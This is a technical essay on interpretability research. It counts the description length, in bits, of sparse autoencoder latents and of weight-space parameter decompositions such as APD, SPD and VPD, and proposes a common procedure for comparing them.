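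Another defense is to measure accuracy on activations not used in training, as Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend for small datasets. A table of training activations will usually fail to reconstruct new ones within the tolerance. This protection weakens as the table grows, because a big enough table will contain something close to most new activations, and how close it has to be depends on ε. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, note that any sparse dictionary turns into such a table as its width goes to infinity.

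Later work has not settled on one convention. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, follow Shannon's setup and treat the SAE's parameters as agreed on in advance by sender and receiver, so they don't count them. They measure the rate as the number of active latents. Leaving the parameters out is harmless when the SAEs have the same number of latents, but a lookup table would get a perfect score. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use blocks of several directions as units and count the dictionary at ½ log₂ *N* bits per free parameter. For the GPT-2 decoder and a million tokens, that would be about 10 bits per number instead of 7, or about 190 bits per token.

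### When splitting a latent saves bits

Larger dictionaries often show feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace one general latent. Splitting can be useful, as in a case Ayonrinde and colleagues cite from Bricken and colleagues, where a small dictionary had one latent for mathematical terminology and larger ones had separate latents for quantifiers and category theory. It can also be wasteful, as when dozens of latents all represented the letter P in different contexts. L0 improves with any split that leaves fewer latents active, whether or not the split is useful.

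In the paper's toy model, two features A and B are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature and represents A and B together by adding their directions. A second dictionary has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", where the direction for "both" is the sum of the other two. The two dictionaries give identical reconstructions, so only their description lengths differ.

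Suppose that A and B are each present 10% of the time. The first dictionary has an L0 of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20 and costs 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits, where H(*p*) is again the entropy of an event of probability *p*. If the features are independent, they occur together 1% of the time, and the second dictionary costs 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01). The table adds a case where they occur together 8% of the time. (The toy model is from the paper, but the numbers are a new calculation.)

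| A and B together | L0, two latents | L0, split | Bits, two latents | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The split scores better on L0 in both cases, but it gives a shorter description only when the features often occur together. At these frequencies, it breaks even when they occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

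When the features are independent, the split takes more bits because a code that describes each latent separately can't use the fact that the three latents are never active together. A joint code would use the same number of bits for both dictionaries. The split also adds a third direction to the decoder, which takes another 5,376 bits in GPT-2. Even in the 8% case, where the split saves a quarter of a bit per token, it takes about 21,000 tokens to save that many bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also mention that if the dictionary size is fixed, a latent used for "both" can't be used for a direction the SAE hasn't captured yet, which might have reduced the loss more.

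Proponents of description length argue that it gives more intuitive latents than sparsity does. That seems right when features occur independently. But description length depends on how often features occur together, not on what they mean. If two unrelated ideas often appear in the same text, a dictionary with a latent for their combination gives the shorter description.

Mencattini and colleagues study this conflict. They assume a known set of true concepts and measure polysemanticity by how far each latent's direction is from the nearest concept's direction. When concepts often occur together, an SAE with a limited number of latents can reduce its error by merging them. They prove that requiring latents to be less polysemantic can never improve the best achievable combination of error and sparsity, which is almost true by definition, since a stricter requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose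 from. Under stronger assumptions, including perpendicular concept directions, they also calculate how much sparsity an SAE loses by not mixing concepts. If the best SAE at some level of sparsity mixes concepts, any SAE with one concept per latent must use more active latents to match its accuracy. Some mixing therefore improves the trade-off between error and sparsity, and how much mixing is best depends on the text used for the test.

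### Codes for hierarchies

Some features imply others. Every bird is an animal, so an "animal" latent should be on whenever a "bird" latent is. A conventional SAE can avoid having both on at once by learning "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which keeps L0 low. If the probability of an animal is *p*(A) and that of a bird is *p*(B), the cost is

H(*p*(A) − *p*(B)) + H(*p*(B))

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest sending "animal" first and "bird" only if "animal" is on. The second message is then needed only a fraction *p*(A) of the time, and the cost is

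H(*p*(A)) + *p*(A) × H(*p*(B|A))

where *p*(B|A) is the share of animals that are birds. This is never longer than the conventional code. It equals the entropy of the three-way outcome (bird, other animal, no animal), which is the least that any code can average.

For rare features, though, the saving is small. Suppose 10% of tokens involve an animal, and half of those involve a bird. The conventional dictionary uses 0.573 bits and the hierarchical code uses 0.569, a difference of less than 1%. The hierarchical code saves more compared with a dictionary that has the same "animal" and "bird" latents but describes them separately, which uses 0.755 bits. So the hierarchical code mainly lets a dictionary keep a general "animal" latent without lengthening the description. L0 is still higher with that latent, at an average of 0.15 active latents per token instead of 0.10. These numbers, too, are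 calculated from the formulas and are not results from the paper.

A tree of latents still satisfies independent additivity, because each child has only one parent and people can read each tree on its own. The decoder has to include the tree, but naming a parent for each of 25,000 latents takes only 25,000 × 14.6 ≈ 365,000 bits, about 0.3% of the bits needed for the directions.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) built an SAE of this kind in *Tree SAE*. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent does. Training reassigns inactive latents to parents where they may be more useful. Its reconstruction was competitive with that of existing SAEs, but the experiments also revealed a weakness in defining a hierarchy by firing alone. One latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "weekdays", had a supposed child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat".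 The parent was weakly active on those words for no apparent reason. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so it qualified as the parent of almost every latent that fired within that 20%.

Comparing description lengths would not reveal such errors. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens, always while that meaningless latent is on, which is 20% of the time. Describing it separately takes H(0.01) = 0.081 bits. Describing it as the meaningless latent's child takes 0.2 × H(0.05) = 0.057 bits, or 29% less. Tree SAEs therefore have a second requirement, based on meaning rather than derived from the code, that the directions of both parent and child point toward the direction of the child's concept.

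It is also unclear how often ordinary SAEs learn parents and children side by side. A common failure is absorption, where a general latent stops firing on cases that a narrower latent covers. *HiPACE* (2026) analyzes a related choice between one shared direction for a whole family of concepts and separate latents for its members. If *k* members are active and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, one latent leaves an error of *k*α², while *k* latents remove the error but incur the sparsity penalty λ another *k* − 1 times. The two options cost the same at

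λ = α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

and a higher penalty favors the shared latent. In a message, the bits for each extra latent play the part of λ, so the choice of tolerance and code can decide which level of a hierarchy appears in the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), on the other hand, predicts that large enough SAEs recover both levels. Its proof covers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. It acknowledges a tension with the splitting and absorption seen in practice, and expects the lost parents to return as dictionaries grow. If so, conditional codes would become more valuable at larger sizes, because more latents would have a parent to be conditioned on.

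### Latents that are only on or off

Another way to save bits is to restrict the values of the latents. If each latent can only be 0 or 1, we only need to record the indices of the active ones, and *B* drops out of the formula. In the GPT-2 example, this would reduce the total from 1,405 bits to 65 × 14.6 = 950, a saving of about a third, provided that the accuracy stayed the same.

Quirke and colleagues trained binary SAEs and transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and compared them with ordinary ones that had the same number of active latents (L0). The binary versions had higher reconstruction error and raised the model's prediction loss more. But a binary latent takes fewer bits to describe, so at equal description length the binary version could use more of them. In the GPT-2 example, 1,405 bits can describe 96 binary latents or 65 ordinary ones. The comparison at equal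 L0 is therefore somewhat unfair to the binary versions, and it is not obvious which kind would be more accurate per bit.

Binary latents were meant to keep uninterpretable information out of the exact strength of a latent's activation, and the average latent did become easier to describe. But some binary latents fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%. The very frequent ones were mostly uninterpretable. When the scores were weighted by how often each latent fired, the ordinary versions scored slightly higher, though a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters favored the binary version with or without this weighting. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information formerly in weak activations had moved into the frequent latents, and they do not recommend binary latents for most purposes.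 Their explanation fits the bit count, since a latent that is on half the time carries one bit per token, the most a binary latent can.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, penalize the bit count during training, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues train many SAEs and then pick the one with the shortest message. Cho, Yang and colleagues can do this because the entropy of binary latents is easy to calculate. They add a second penalty that discourages pairs of latents from varying together, because the sum of the latents' separate entropies overestimates their joint entropy unless they are independent. This penalty covers only pairs, so some overestimate can remain.

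The method gave the correct entropy for artificial data whose entropy was known. For Llama 3.2 1B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers each, it gave less than 700 bits per activation. In a storage test, the method shrank about 16.7 gigabytes of activations to between 141 and 270 megabytes, including the autoencoder. But the reconstructions were far from exact. Their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.68 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction.

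Cho and colleagues also tried combining several binary latents into one value with more levels. For a fixed number of combined values, the reconstruction error fell from 0.0110 with one bit per value to 0.0077 with two, 0.0070 with three and 0.0066 with four. Three-quarters of the improvement came from the second bit, so the 7 bits per value in the GPT-2 example may be more than an SAE needs.

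## Counting the bits in a decomposition of the weights

Researchers who decompose a network's weights include description length in the training loss, instead of using it to choose among finished decompositions. The message whose length they measure lists the parts of the weights that matter on a given input. A receiver who has the dictionary of parts can add up the listed parts, run the network with the sum as its weights, and get nearly the same output.

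### The ideal loss

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They write all the weights of a network as one long vector θ* and look for *C* parameter components. The components should add up to θ*, the network should need few of them on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible, which means that its matrices have low rank. (The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it.)

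The last two requirements come from counting bits. Suppose every component is a rank-one piece of a single matrix. As with SAE latents, the sender lists only the active components. It uses log₂ *C* bits for each component's index and α bits (in place of *B*) for how much the component contributes to the output.

Some pieces may always be active together, and then the list wastes an index on each of them. With 1,000 components and α = 8, two such pieces cost 2 × (8 + 10) = 36 bits as separate components, but 2 × 8 + 10 = 26 bits as one component of rank two. Braun and colleagues therefore allow components of any rank, spread over any number of matrices, and charge α bits for each rank but only one index for the whole component. The description length for an input *x* is then

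L(*x*) = Σ (α × total rank + log₂ *C*)

where the sum runs over the active components and the total rank counts all of a component's matrices. Multiplying out gives log₂ *C* times the number of active components, plus α times the sum of their ranks.

With α = 0, rank adds nothing to the description length, so the description is shortest when everything is merged into one component. That component is the original network, and its index takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. As α goes to infinity, the index becomes negligible, and any merger that sometimes brings along an unneeded piece lengthens the description. The components therefore break up into rank-one pieces, except where pieces are always active together, because merging those saves an index and never adds an unneeded rank. For values in between, α determines how often two pieces have to occur together for merging them to shorten the description.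 Braun and colleagues use α to set the resolution of the decomposition, although it entered the derivation as a number of bits.

The components must add up to θ*, and the loss enforces this with a term separate from the code, the squared difference between θ* and their sum. A decomposition can meet this requirement and have a very short message but still explain the network wrongly. Braun and colleagues imagine a set of small expert networks, one for each task, that have nothing to do with how the original network works. If the last component is θ* minus all the experts, the components add up to θ* and each input needs only one expert. To exclude such cases, they require that the output stay the same when any combination of the inactive components is partly or fully removed. The experts fail this test because there is no reason to expect an expert to work after half of the last component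 is added to its weights.

### Stand-ins for the count and the rank

Gradient descent can't minimize the number of active components or their ranks directly, because both jump from one whole number to the next.

APD replaces the count with a procedure in two steps. It first estimates how much the output would change without component *c*:

A*c*(*x*) = √(mean over outputs *o* of (∂*fₒ*/∂θ · P*c*)²)

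Here ∂*fₒ*/∂θ is the gradient of one output with respect to all the weights, and the dot product with P*c* approximates the effect of removing that component. APD then keeps the *k* components with the largest values, runs the network on their sum alone, and trains them to reproduce the original output. This improves accuracy for a fixed number of active components, whereas the ideal loss would let that number adjust. Braun and colleagues also tried penalizing the attributions directly, but this worked less well, and they do not know why.

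For the rank, they use the singular values λ of each matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The stand-in is

Σ |λ|ᵖ

with *p* between 0 and 1, and it approaches the rank as *p* approaches 0. With *p* = ½, singular values of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, while 2 and 0 give only 1.41, so training favors fewer directions. But unlike the rank, this penalty also grows with the size of the weights. That may be part of the reason why APD's components came out about 10% too small in two toy models.

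The gradients are another weak point because they underestimate the effect of a complete removal when an attention head already puts almost all its weight on one position. Small changes hardly affect such a head. The researcher also has to guess *k*. In a toy network that used one function at a time on average, *k* = 1 produced more components that mixed two functions, while *k* = 1.28 spread some functions over several components.

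### Rank-one pieces and learned importances

APD is impractical for anything but toy networks, because each component is a vector as long as θ*. For a network with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes only 1,536 numbers.

In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which works with such pieces, called subcomponents, from the start. The number of subcomponents in a matrix can exceed its rank, so they can describe computations in superposition. Using subcomponents also removes the need for a penalty on rank. Every active subcomponent adds the same α + log₂ *C* bits to the message, so the shortest message has the fewest active subcomponents.

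SPD also drops the gradients and the fixed *k*. A small trained network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance *g*. Training then tests the prediction by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1, so *m* lies between *g* and 1. If the output changes, the loss goes up, and training has to raise some of the importances or change the subcomponents. The random masks stand in for Braun and colleagues' requirement about removal in any combination, which nobody could check exhaustively.

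The loss has four terms. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. Two more measure the change in output, one with masks on all matrices at once and the other with masks on one matrix at a time, because masking everything at once gives a noisy signal. The last, Σ|*g*|ᵖ, keeps the importances *g* low. Without it, training could set every *g* to 1 and reproduce the network perfectly.

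This simplification splits mechanisms that have higher rank or span several matrices into pieces. In the toy models, Bushnaq and colleagues knew the correct decomposition and could group the pieces by eye. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers and found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small, though they decomposed only one of its layers.

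### Random masks and worst-case masks

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model using a third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD keeps the importances and masks of SPD but adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible and a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often.

To see why random masks are not enough, suppose two subcomponents cancel out, one adding 1 to some output and the other subtracting 1. Removing both changes nothing, so training might give both an importance of 0. With random masks, the output then shifts by the difference of two random numbers, which is zero on average and typically about 0.4 either way. With 100 such pairs, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically around 4. Someone who picks the masks on purpose can keep every positive subcomponent, remove every negative one, and shift the output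 by 100. (The numbers are an illustration and not from the paper.)

VPD searches for such masks by gradient ascent. At each training step, an optimizer adjusts the values of *r* to increase the KL divergence between the original and the masked network, and training then updates the subcomponents and importances to reduce it. The optimizer takes only three steps each time, but it keeps its values of *r* from one batch to the next.

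An unlimited search would be too strict. In theoretical models of superposition, many circuits are idle on any given input, and each still adds a little noise of random sign. This noise is harmless as long as it mostly cancels, but by the same arithmetic as before, the optimizer could keep all the positive noise and remove the negative. Every idle circuit would then count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch faults that affect many inputs, so they prevent the optimizer from tailoring its masks to a single text. It has to reuse its masks on new texts during training and use one set of masks for a whole batch during evaluation.

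VPD also changes how the subcomponents add up to the original weights. The difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents becomes an extra component Δ, so the total is exact by definition. The importance of Δ is always 0, so the masks can remove it at any time and the network must work without it. Because Δ can have a high rank, it could contain a lot of computation, so a further penalty keeps it small.

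The table shows each term's contribution at the end of training, calculated by multiplying its published coefficient by its published value. Bushnaq and colleagues compute the penalties on importance and frequency together, with half as much weight on frequency.

| Term | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, worst-case masks | 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.29 |
| KL divergence, random masks | 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.12 |
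| Importance and frequency | 0.0002 | 1,102 | 0.22 |
| Squared size of Δ | 10,000,000 | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |

Almost all of the loss comes from the last row, whose coefficient is mostly arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues advise raising it until the leftover weights no longer matter, and say that raising it too far is usually safe. So the total loss can't serve as a description length, and we would learn little from comparing the totals of two decompositions.

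The third row does penalize length. With 205 active subcomponents per position, the penalty averages about 5.4 per active subcomponent, or roughly 0.001 nats after multiplying by the coefficient. Training therefore tends to keep a subcomponent active only where it lowers the KL terms by at least that much. An index takes about 13 bits, so the penalty is somewhere near 0.00008 nats per bit. Raising the coefficient would give a shorter and less accurate description, at another point on the frontier.

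The exponent *p* also falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at *p* = 2, but 0.40 at *p* = 0.4. The penalty is therefore much closer to a count of active subcomponents late in training. The higher early values of *p* make optimization easier.

### Why frequent use costs more

Limiting subcomponents to rank one does not guarantee that each serves only one function. Two unrelated circuits can share a subcomponent if they are rarely in use at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in subcomponents that seemed to do one thing when the input pointed along their reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a subcomponent in two can't lower the number of active subcomponents, because at least one of the halves is needed wherever the original was.

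The frequency penalty rewards the split. If a subcomponent is important at *s* positions in a batch, the two penalties together come to

*s* + ½ *s* log₂(1 + *s*)

A batch has 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. A subcomponent that is important at half of them has *s* = 16,384 and costs 8 per use, or 4.0 averaged over all positions. Two subcomponents that are each important at a quarter of the positions cost 7.5 each per use, or 3.75 together averaged over all positions. Without the frequency penalty, each version would cost 0.5 on average.

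Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm with an argument about precision. A sender has to round the weights of a subcomponent, and with *b* bits per number the rounding error is about *a*₁2⁻ᵇ. At each position where the subcomponent matters, a small error δ raises the KL divergence by about *a*₂δⁿ, for some whole number *n*. To keep the total damage over *s* positions below ε, the sender needs

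*s* × *a*₂ × (*a*₁2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ < ε

and taking logarithms gives

*b* > (1/*n*) log₂ *s* + constant

A subcomponent that matters 16 times as often therefore needs 4/*n* extra bits per number. If we count these bits every time the subcomponent is used, their total over the batch grows as *s* log₂ *s*, which is the form of the penalty.

The argument assumes that a small error does the same damage for every subcomponent. It also depends on counting the bits at every use, which makes sense if the sender transmits the weights again for each position, to a receiver who sees only that position. If the sender transmits the dictionary once, the extra bits are sent only once, and splitting a subcomponent roughly doubles what it adds to the dictionary. A good code also gives frequently used subcomponents shorter indices. So the same split can shorten the message under one scheme and lengthen it under another.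 Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

### The 2026 decomposition in bits

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed matrices that hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The last column of the table is a new calculation that uses log₂ 9,972 ≈ 13.3 bits per index.

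| Layer | Alive | Active per position | Bits for indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 592 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 251 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 658 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 1,222 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2,723 |

Naming the active subcomponents thus takes about 2,720 bits per position. As with SAE latents, this is an upper bound. The entropy of the pattern would be about 1,440 bits if all subcomponents were active equally often, and it is lower in practice.

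The message lists which subcomponents are on but, unlike an SAE's message, uses no bits for their values. The receiver computes how strongly each one responds by running the network on the text.

Each attention subcomponent in the dictionary contains 1,536 numbers and each MLP subcomponent 3,840, so the 9,972 live subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The decomposition may therefore be no shorter than the network. But if the dictionary is sent once for a billion tokens, at 8 bits per number, it adds only 0.1 to 0.3 bits per position. If the receiver sees a single position and has no dictionary, the sender would have to include the weights of the 205 active subcomponents. These take 2.5 to 6.3 million bits, or 1 to 3% of what it would take to send all the matrices.

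Neither message includes the network that predicts the importances. In VPD, this is an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the model's activations at all layers and positions, including later positions that the model itself can't yet use. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The sender can keep this network, like the encoder of an SAE, but anyone who wants a list for a new text needs it.

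Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could predict the level of detail at which each subcomponent becomes necessary. A single decomposition would then provide a frontier of descriptions, from short, rough ones to long ones that fully recover the model's performance. The current importances do this only partly, because training pushes them toward 0 or 1.

It is unclear how well VPD works on larger models. In a May 2026 post, recorded by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the VPD team called parameter decomposition more or less ready for use at scale. But when Cao and colleagues ran VPD on single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, the results were close to uninterpretable. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated another, and it picked the odd one out 20% and 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.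 VPD was the rival method in their study, so they may have tuned it less well than its inventors would.

Their own method trains components to reproduce each matrix's output, which avoids sending a learning signal through all the later layers. It split GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, with 32 active per matrix on average. The indices of the active components across all 72 matrices take up to 29,000 bits per position, about ten times as many as for the four-layer model.

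Another way to save compute is to decompose only part of what a network does. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look for the components that process chosen inputs and leave all other inputs to one catch-all component of high rank. Under the ideal loss, this component would add a lot to the loss wherever it is active, but it adds nothing on the chosen inputs if it is never needed to process them.

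### Grouping subcomponents

VPD brings back the choice that SPD had put off, of when to merge pieces into a larger component. Bushnaq and colleagues do this after training, by minimizing

Σ *s* × (log₂ *k* + α × *r*)

over all groups, where *k* is the number of groups, *s* is the number of positions at which a group is active and *r* is its total rank. A group is active whenever at least one of its members is. This is the ideal loss of APD again, summed over a dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret its two parts as messages to different receivers. One already has the dictionary and needs only the index of each active group. The other sees a single position and needs the matrices themselves, whose length grows with the rank.

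The condition for merging two groups follows from counting the positions. Suppose two subcomponents are each active at *s* positions, and a fraction *q* of these positions is shared. As separate groups, they cost

2*s* × (log₂ *k* + α)

A merged group is active wherever either of them is. That is 2*s* positions minus the *qs* that this counts twice, and each now carries a rank of 2, so the cost is

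(2 − *q*)*s* × (log₂ *k* + 2α)

(A formula in the paper's appendix has the number of shared positions here in place of the union. Taken literally, it would make two subcomponents that never occur together free of charge once merged. The union gives the threshold that the paper states.) If *k* is large enough that losing one group hardly changes log₂ *k*, the merged version is shorter when

α < *q* / (1 − *q*) × ½ log₂ *k*

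For *k* = 10,000, which is close to the number of living subcomponents, ½ log₂ *k* is 6.64.

| Shared positions | Merge if α is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 99% | 658 |

The approximation leaves out an effect that matters for rare subcomponents. Every merger slightly shortens the indices of all the other groups. With 205 active groups per position and *k* = 10,000, this saves 0.03 bits per position. Merging two subcomponents that never occur together adds an unneeded rank whenever either is active. If each is active at a fraction *f* of positions, this adds 2α*f* bits per position. At α = 6.6, the merger therefore shortens the description if *f* is below about 1 in 450, even if the two subcomponents are unrelated. (This calculation is not in the paper.) This happens because every index has the same length, log₂ *k*. If rare groups had longer codewords, merging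 an unrelated pair would save only one bit per use, and it would shorten the description only for α below 1.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually picks one of the few merges that shorten the description most, with some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck. It continues until one group is left, and Bushnaq and colleagues then go back to the point where merging stopped saving bits.

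They rarely used the resulting groups, because most subcomponents were understandable on their own, and they did not tune α carefully. The method also compares activity only at the same position, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts work at different positions, such as an attention head that compares the current token with an earlier one.

The right value of α depends on what it is meant to measure. In the derivation of APD, α is the precision of one reported contribution. At 7 bits, the value used for SAE latents in the GPT-2 example, two subcomponents merge if they share more than 51% of their positions. In the clustering cost, α is the description length of a rank-one matrix. Even the smaller attention matrices have 1,536 numbers per rank, so at 8 bits per number, α would be 12,288 bits, and two subcomponents would merge only if they shared more than 99.9% of their positions.

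## Putting both kinds of explanation into one code

The SAE for GPT-2 needed about 1,405 bits per token, and naming the active subcomponents of the four-layer model took about 2,720 bits per position. The difference between these figures would be meaningless even if both came from the same network, because they are lengths of different messages. The SAE's message describes an activation to someone who has not seen the text, while the list of subcomponents identifies which weights matter for a text the receiver already has. A fair comparison has to give both receivers the same starting information and the same task.

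### What the receiver starts with

Each kind of message assumes a different receiver:

| Message | Has the text | Has from the network | Gets once | Gets at each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | no | nothing | decoder | indices and values |
| Subcomponents, whole dataset | yes | everything not decomposed | all subcomponents | indices |
| Subcomponents, one position | yes | everything not decomposed | nothing | the active subcomponents themselves |

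In all three cases, the machinery that selects the active units (the SAE's encoder or the causal importance network) stays with the sender.

A receiver with the text and the whole network can compute every activation, so

H(activation | text, network) = 0

and the SAE's 1,405 bits would add nothing. A receiver without the text has the opposite problem with a list of subcomponents, which gives the weights to use but not the input to use them on.

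An example from the comments on a LessWrong post, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, shows how much the two lengths can differ. Suppose the inputs to an MLP lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and the MLP only rotates the plane. A transcoder would still use different latents for different parts of the curve, even though the curve is a pattern in the data that the MLP doesn't use. The rotation is a 2 × 2 matrix, so two rank-one pieces describe it completely. A more complicated curve would lengthen the description of the activations but not that of the weights. The post's writers agreed that ordinary transcoders have this problem.

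Another commenter replied that most of an SAE's value lies in finding concepts people can understand, whether or not the network computes with them. For that purpose, the activations may be the right thing to describe. But the SAE and a list of weights would then describe different things, so they could not be ranked against each other.

### A common task

The following procedure puts the methods on an equal footing:

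1. Decide what the receiver has and must produce. In the calculations below, the receiver has the text and the whole network except its MLP matrices, and must reproduce the network's predictions. The explanation replaces the MLPs, and each layer reads the errors of the earlier ones.
2. Set one tolerance for the loss of accuracy.
3. Set one dataset size, *N* positions.
4. Count the bits for the dictionary, the indices and any values the receiver can't compute, rounding as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
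5. Decide whether to count the machinery that selects the active units.

Fel and colleagues offer a precedent for choosing the tolerance. Before comparing decompositions of the image model DINOv3, they rounded its activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple readouts still performed. Classification and segmentation barely got worse until the rounded activations explained only about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. They then measured description length at those levels of explained variance. A comparison that includes weight decompositions needs a tolerance on the network's output instead, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy loss.

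Fel and colleagues also write out the whole sum. With *k* of *G* units active, the length per position is

L = log₂ C(*G*, *k*) + L(values) + L(residual) + L(dictionary) / *N*

where C(*G*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *G*. The residual is whatever the explanation missed, sent only as precisely as the tolerance requires. If the explanation meets the tolerance without help, this term is zero.

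The first term is shorter than a list of separate indices because the order of the units doesn't matter. Listing 32 of 32,768 latents one by one takes 32 × 15 = 480 bits, but naming them as a set takes 362. The formula also handles units of different sizes. Naming 4 of 1,000 blocks, each with three directions, takes 35 bits, while naming 12 of 3,000 separate directions takes 110.

The sender only has to transmit the values that the receiver can't compute. A transcoder reads the MLP's input, which the receiver has, so the receiver can compute a latent's value using the latent's read direction. The same is true of a subcomponent. An SAE trained on the MLP's output reads that output, which the receiver doesn't have, so the sender has to transmit the SAE's latent values.

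The dictionary should include only units that activate on the data. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) builds a similar penalty into training. Its loss has separate terms for the reconstruction error, the coefficients and the dictionary. The dictionary term sums the largest coefficient of each entry across the data. An unused entry adds nothing to this term, and using an entry again at the same strength adds nothing more. For a finished decomposition, the equivalent is to drop the dead units. This matters a great deal for subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues started with 26,624 subcomponents in the MLPs, or 102 million numbers, and most of the subcomponents died. In their transcoders, nearly all the latents stayed alive.

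The number of entries does not determine the stored size either. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, each decoder direction has nonzero weights in only *d* fixed positions, and the encoder reuses the decoder's weights. An ordinary SAE with 4,096 latents and 512-dimensional activations stores 2 × 4,096 × 512 ≈ 4.2 million weights. With *d* = 32, a value chosen for illustration, the expander version would store 4,096 × 32 ≈ 131,000 weights, plus a rule for generating the nonzero positions.

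### Who selects the active units

The last step of the procedure is the most debatable. A transcoder latent is active if its input crosses a threshold, so someone with the transcoder's read directions can work out which latents are active, and no indices have to be sent. A parameter component, as Braun and colleagues point out, is active if it had a causal influence later in the network. A subcomponent's read direction gives only the strength of its response, not whether the response matters later.

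The causal importance network, which has about 540 million parameters, predicts this. It takes activations from the original network as input, so a receiver who could run it would already have the MLPs that the explanation is supposed to replace.

There are good reasons to leave selectors out of the count, although including them all would make the bookkeeping simplest. A list of active units explains what happened on a given text, and a reader can check it by running those units, however the sender found them. Counting the selector would also make the score depend on engineering choices that have nothing to do with the units. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues say they have explored the depth of their causal importance network less than some other settings. If a network half the size worked as well, the message would shrink by billions of bits even though the decomposition stayed the same.

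A free selector can encode the answer in its choice of units. Naming one of the model's 50,277 tokens takes 15.6 bits, and the lists discussed here are about a hundred times longer. A selector with access to the original output could use a dictionary with one unit per token and select the unit for the right token. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it is trivial to train for near-perfect accuracy with only the selected subcomponents on, so they train with the others partly on.

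So it seems best to leave the selector out only if it receives just the input to the layer it serves, as a transcoder's encoder does, or if the units also pass tests in which unlisted units are partly on. If the explanation is meant to make predictions about new texts without the original network, we have to count the selector.

### Three ways of counting active units

Bushnaq and colleagues did not convert their comparison into bits. They plotted accuracy against three counts of what is active:

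- Active units per module, where a module is one transcoder or one weight matrix.
- Active units per MLP reconstruction, which adjusts for the two matrices in each MLP and for cross-layer latents that write to several layers.
- Total active parameters, which adjusts for the size of the units.

A per-layer transcoder latent has a read direction and a write direction of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. An MLP subcomponent connects the 768 dimensions of the residual stream to the 3,072 neurons, so it has 3,840 numbers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes cross-layer latents, which can write to all later layers. In a four-layer model, a latent in the first layer has one read direction and four write directions, one for each layer, so it also has 3,840 numbers, while a latent in the last layer has only 1,536.

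The table shows how the counts diverge when every module has 16 active units.

| Count | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders | Subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Per MLP reconstruction | 16 | 40 on average | 32 |
| Total active parameters | 98,304 | 172,032 | 491,520 |

The cross-layer average is 40 because the four MLP outputs use 16, 32, 48 and 64 latents. The subcomponents use five times as many numbers as the per-layer transcoders by the last count, but the two are equal by the first count.

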